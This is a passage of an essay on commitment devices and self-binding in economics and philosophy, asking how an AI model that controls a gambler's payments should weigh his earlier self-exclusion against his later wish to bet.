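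The same rule can rank choices that cover longer periods. With the β used above, a man who had to choose between gambling every evening and never gambling would pick never, even at the door, as long as at least one more evening lay ahead. The rule therefore ranks never gambling above gambling every night, but it still doesn't settle whether he should gamble tonight.

Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to discard some choices. According to Infante and colleagues, these are choices made in conditions that impaired the person's ability to take in information or to do what he wanted. Evidence of such conditions could count against either the gambler's choice to be bound or his later one.

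| Evidence of | Reason to doubt the registration | Reason to doubt the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol or exhaustion | He signed up drunk at three in the morning | He is drunk when he pays |
| A false belief | He thought it would last a weekend | He thinks a win is due after a run of losses |
| Pressure | His wife stood over him until he signed | The site offers a bonus that expires in ten minutes |
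| A passing mood | He had just lost the month's rent | He is trying to win the rent back |

The table leaves out weakness of will because it is hard to establish independently. To show that the urge stopped him from doing what he wanted, the analyst must already know what he wanted. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein's discussion of obesity is circular in the same way, because its only evidence that people are reasoning badly is that they weigh more than is good for them. An assistant that treated the bet itself as proof of impairment would also be reasoning in a circle.

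Some signs of an overpowering urge can be recognised without knowing whether the gambler should bet. Bernheim and Rangel's earlier work on addiction describes a "hot" state in which people respond automatically to cues. If the gambler paid within a minute of each message from the site and never bet on days without one, that would suggest he was responding to a cue. Starting a payment, cancelling it and starting it again would suggest a struggle. Neither sign is proof. Someone who enjoys betting might welcome the messages as reminders, for example.

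When the evidence discredits both choices or neither, Bernheim and Rangel's advice is "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". An economist can do that, but the assistant can't, because the payment will either go through or not.

### A preference over menus

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer start from people's choices between sets of options, which they call menus. Someone who bars himself from the casino has chosen the menu {home} over the menu {home, casino}. In their model, each option has a value u, which is what it is worth apart from any temptation, and a pull v, which measures how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest u + v, and

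value of a menu = max(u + v) − max(v)

where each maximum runs over everything on the menu. Subtracting the strongest pull accounts for the cost of having the temptation there.

Suppose staying at home has a u of 2 and a v of 0, and going to the casino has a u of 0 and a v of 3.

| Menu | What he does | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Home only | Stays at home | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Home and casino, with a pull of 3 | Gambles, since 3 beats 2 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
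| Home and casino, with a pull of 1 | Stays at home, since 2 beats 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

If the casino's pull is 3, he loses 2 when it stays open, the whole value of his evening at home. If the pull is 1, he stays at home whether or not the casino is open, but he would still give up as much as 1 unit to have it closed, because resisting takes effort. This case fits the participants in Toussaert's experiment who wanted a tempting story removed even though they expected to ignore it. In the β model, by contrast, someone who is sure of resisting gains nothing from a block.

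The man can prefer the shorter menu without wishing to be rid of his urge or having any opinion about it, because the calculation includes no preference about preferences. An assistant that saw him accept a block would therefore have no reason to infer that he has such a preference. Nor should it conclude from his six months without trying to bet that the block was pointless.

In the model, a leaky register is also worth joining if it weakens the pull of gambling enough to keep him at home. Suppose the trouble of finding an offshore site cuts that pull from 3 to 1.5. He stays at home, and the evening is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, more than the 0 he would get without the register. If the pull falls only to 2.5, he gambles anyway and the register gains him nothing.

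In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the bet is not a mistake, since with the casino open he chose what best satisfied him, temptation included. Even so, the model gives a reason to refuse the payment, because he benefits from a block only if it really removes the option. If the assistant might relent after enough argument, the casino is still an option, and he would spend the evening resisting it or giving in. If the model is right, a block he can rely on is worth more to him than one the assistant reconsiders every time he asks.

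The model's weak point is its reliance on the choice of menu. It uses the ranking people make before temptation arrives as the measure of what is good for them, so it favors the earlier choice by assumption. A man who had himself barred from the casino to calm his wife would also choose the shorter menu, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the casino tempted him.

### Hard cases for the calm choice

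If early, calm and forward-looking choices should always overrule later ones, they should do so even in cases unlike gambling. In each of the following cases, the person making the commitment has thought about the future and knows what they will later want.

A woman with anorexia might lock her food cupboard and give a friend the key because she knows she will be hungry in the evening. She made the plan when she was calm, she wants her wish to be thin to defeat her hunger, and she regards the hunger as foreign to her. Frankfurt's test supports the lock, and so does the menu formula, since she prefers the menu without food. Schelling mentions a proposal by the philosopher Jon Elster that the authentic self is the one that plans ahead and sets traps for the other, and here the planner is the self in the grip of the illness.

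The friend should hand back the key, on two possible grounds. The first is that the illness distorts the judgement behind the plan, for example by making a dangerously thin woman believe that she is fat. That is a fault in Bernheim and Rangel's sense, and the friend can recognise it without first deciding how much the woman ought to eat. The second is that she may die. Acting on this ground overrides her wishes for the sake of her health, and none of the arguments for the earlier choice can justify that, because they all rest on her own preferences.

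Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) involves no illness. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that she should regard the man who asks for the land back as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

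Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one cannot release her from it. But the long-run standard does not support her refusal, because it corrects for the extra weight people put on the present moment, and the older man is not asking for an immediate pleasure. His values have changed. Unlike Thaler's guests, he does not admit that he is acting against his better judgement. He will not wake the next morning wishing that she had refused. Schelling's rival selves take turns, but the nobleman's younger self will not return. The older man may also have learned something about estates, peasants or politics that the young one did not know.

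For the gambler, this suggests watching whether the later preference lasts. If he bets on Saturdays and regrets it on Sundays, his wishes alternate. If he has wanted every day for two years to return to betting, he is more like the nobleman, and there is little case for holding him to the registration.

Calm people also misjudge how they will feel later. The psychologist and economist George Loewenstein described a "hot–cold empathy gap", in which people who feel no strong urge underestimate how powerful it will be. Sugden retells Thaler and Sunstein's story of Tom, a dieter who accepts a business dinner expecting to stop at one glass of wine and then faces a second bottle and a dessert trolley. Mistakes like Tom's are usually a reason for stronger blocks, since he did not protect himself enough. But a calm person can also underestimate how much she will need what she is giving up. Schelling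 considers someone who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic, tells the surgeon to ignore his screams, and finds the pain worse than he could have imagined. When he later pleads with the surgeon, he knows how bad the pain is, which he did not know when he gave the instruction.

Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that shows how hard it is to tell whether people misjudge their wants when they are hungry or when they have just eaten. Workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, whatever the time of delivery. The hungry workers may have overestimated how much they would want a Mars bar, or those who had just eaten may have underestimated it. Researchers could rely more on calm choices if they asked people afterwards how the snack had suited them.

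### How people get out

The rules for leaving a commitment device determine in practice how much authority the earlier choice has. Schelling found that American law in the early 1980s gave it none. Someone could check into a weight-loss clinic and ask the staff to hold him, but they had to let him go when he asked to leave. He could bind himself to another person by contract, but could not make a legally binding promise to himself. National gambling registers have since given some such promises official support, though the registers bind the betting companies and not the gambler.

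The psychiatric self-binding directive is a more drastic device. A person with a recurring illness, such as bipolar disorder, states while well that clinicians should admit or treat her in a future episode even if she then refuses. Schelling discusses an early proposal of this kind and cites Rebecca Dresser's legal analysis, which showed that it could conflict with constitutional rights, including the right to travel. The Netherlands and some American states now allow versions of these directives.

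| | Gambling register | Self-binding directive |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | At once | When a described episode begins |
| Who decides that the earlier wish applies | Nobody, because it applies throughout the term | Clinicians, and in some systems a court |
| What the person loses | Access to licensed betting | Freedom to refuse treatment or leave hospital |
| How it ends | The term runs out, or she applies to leave | The episode or a set period ends |
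| Changing one's mind | Usually has to wait | Usually possible while well |

A gambling self-exclusion register treats every request to bet during its term the same way, so nobody has to assess the gambler's state of mind. This makes it hard to argue one's way out, but it also binds people whose reasons for joining no longer apply. A psychiatric advance directive is meant to bind a person only while she is ill, and she can revoke it when she is well. Somebody therefore has to judge correctly whether she is ill. Because a mistake could confine a healthy woman who has changed her mind, psychiatric law requires safeguards that a betting register does not need.

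A waiting period avoids some of the difficulty. Schelling notes that the law mainly guards against impetuous acts by delaying them, as with marriage licences, because an impetuous self may not stay in control until the delay ends. The wait before British banks lift a gambling block works the same way, and nobody has to judge the customer's state of mind.

Any exit must also allow for good reasons that nobody foresaw. Schelling imagines a man who has arranged to pay a forfeit if he smokes and then learns that he is terminally ill, so quitting no longer benefits him. Schelling also worries that people may not bind themselves freely. Once commitment devices are available, courts, employers and spouses can demand that people use them. He cites a judge in Los Angeles who offered a woman convicted of welfare fraud probation if she agreed to sterilisation. An exit that people can use privately would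 protect someone who agreed under pressure, but it would also help someone evading their own plan.

### Three policies for an assistant

The three policies compared here extend these writers' arguments to an assistant that controls a gambler's payments, a case none of them discusses. The numbers are invented.

The assistant could treat the registration as the man's true preference and act on it everywhere. The long-run standard comes closest to supporting this policy, and Armstrong's proposal to correct behaviour by higher-order preferences would support it if the man endorsed his registration. The policy's advantage is reliability, which the menu model shows to be valuable. But the man barred himself only from licensed betting, and only for six months, and the assistant would conclude from that one form that he should never gamble anywhere. Under the same policy, it would also help the woman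 with anorexia keep her cupboard locked.

A second policy is to weigh both acts as evidence and do whatever is likely to be best for him. This suits researchers who infer preferences from behaviour, and it can take account of drink, false beliefs and a wife's pressure. Suppose that, by the long-run standard, stopping a bet leaves a tempted man 4 units better off, and that it leaves a man who really likes gambling 2 units worse off. The assistant should then stop the payment if it thinks the probability that he is tempted is more than one third. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, that probability was 0.49 after one breach. If the assistant treats every further attempt to pay as another breach, it falls to 0.34 after the second and 0.22, below the threshold, after the third.

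The assistant would therefore hold up the first two payments and approve the third. A man with a strong urge could get a payment approved by asking three times, and he would soon learn this. A better learner would treat three requests in one evening as far from independent evidence, but it would still have to decide how many evenings of asking amount to a change of mind.

The assistant could instead treat the commitment as an instruction with a set scope, a time limit and a way to cancel. When the man registers, it asks whether he also wants it to hold up gambling payments, which kinds of gambling he means, for how long, and how he wants to be able to cancel. It then does what he asked until the time limit ends. If he cancels, the cancellation takes effect after a wait he agreed to in advance. He is relying on the assistant much as Schelling imagined someone relying on a guardian who controls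 his bank account and car keys.

| The man asks to | True preference | Weighing the evidence | Limited instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the offshore site on the twentieth | Refuses | Holds it up, but may give way if he persists | Holds it up if he asked for this |
| Buy a lottery ticket in a shop | Refuses | Probably approves | Approves, unless he included lotteries |
| Bet the day after the term ends | Refuses | Depends on his record | Approves |
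| End the arrangement | Treats the request as temptation | Counts it as evidence | Starts the agreed wait |

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives some general support for this third policy. It argues that it is unclear what aligning an AI system with a person means once his preferences change or conflict, and that an assistant should instead follow standards for a good assistant, agreed on by the people it affects. A good human secretary asked to keep the man off betting sites until the summer would do so without lecturing him about lottery tickets. The policy also avoids ruling on which self is real. The man decides in advance how much authority his earlier choice will have, and he can end the arrangement by waiting out the delay.

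On the twentieth, though, the assistant may have no such instruction. The man asked betting companies to refuse him and said nothing to his assistant. A friend who knows a man has sworn off drink would not normally take his car keys before anyone had started drinking, and the registration alone does not authorise the assistant to refuse his payments. It does justify reminding him of it and asking whether he wants the payment held for three days. If he says no, the assistant should probably pay, and raise the matter again on a quiet morning, when the urge to bet is less likely to determine his answer. This will sometimes let a tempted man lose money that a stricter assistant would have saved him.

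A limited instruction also does not settle the hard cases by itself. The woman with anorexia could ask the assistant to block her evening grocery orders for a month, with a three-day wait to cancel. To refuse, the assistant would need a standard about serious harm that does not come from her instructions. The nobleman would ask for an arrangement he could never cancel, because he fears that his older self would cancel it. An assistant that always required a way out would be siding with that older self decades in advance. That may still be the better policy for software that controls people's money, because a young man who was wrong about land reform, or about himself, would otherwise have no way to correct the mistake.
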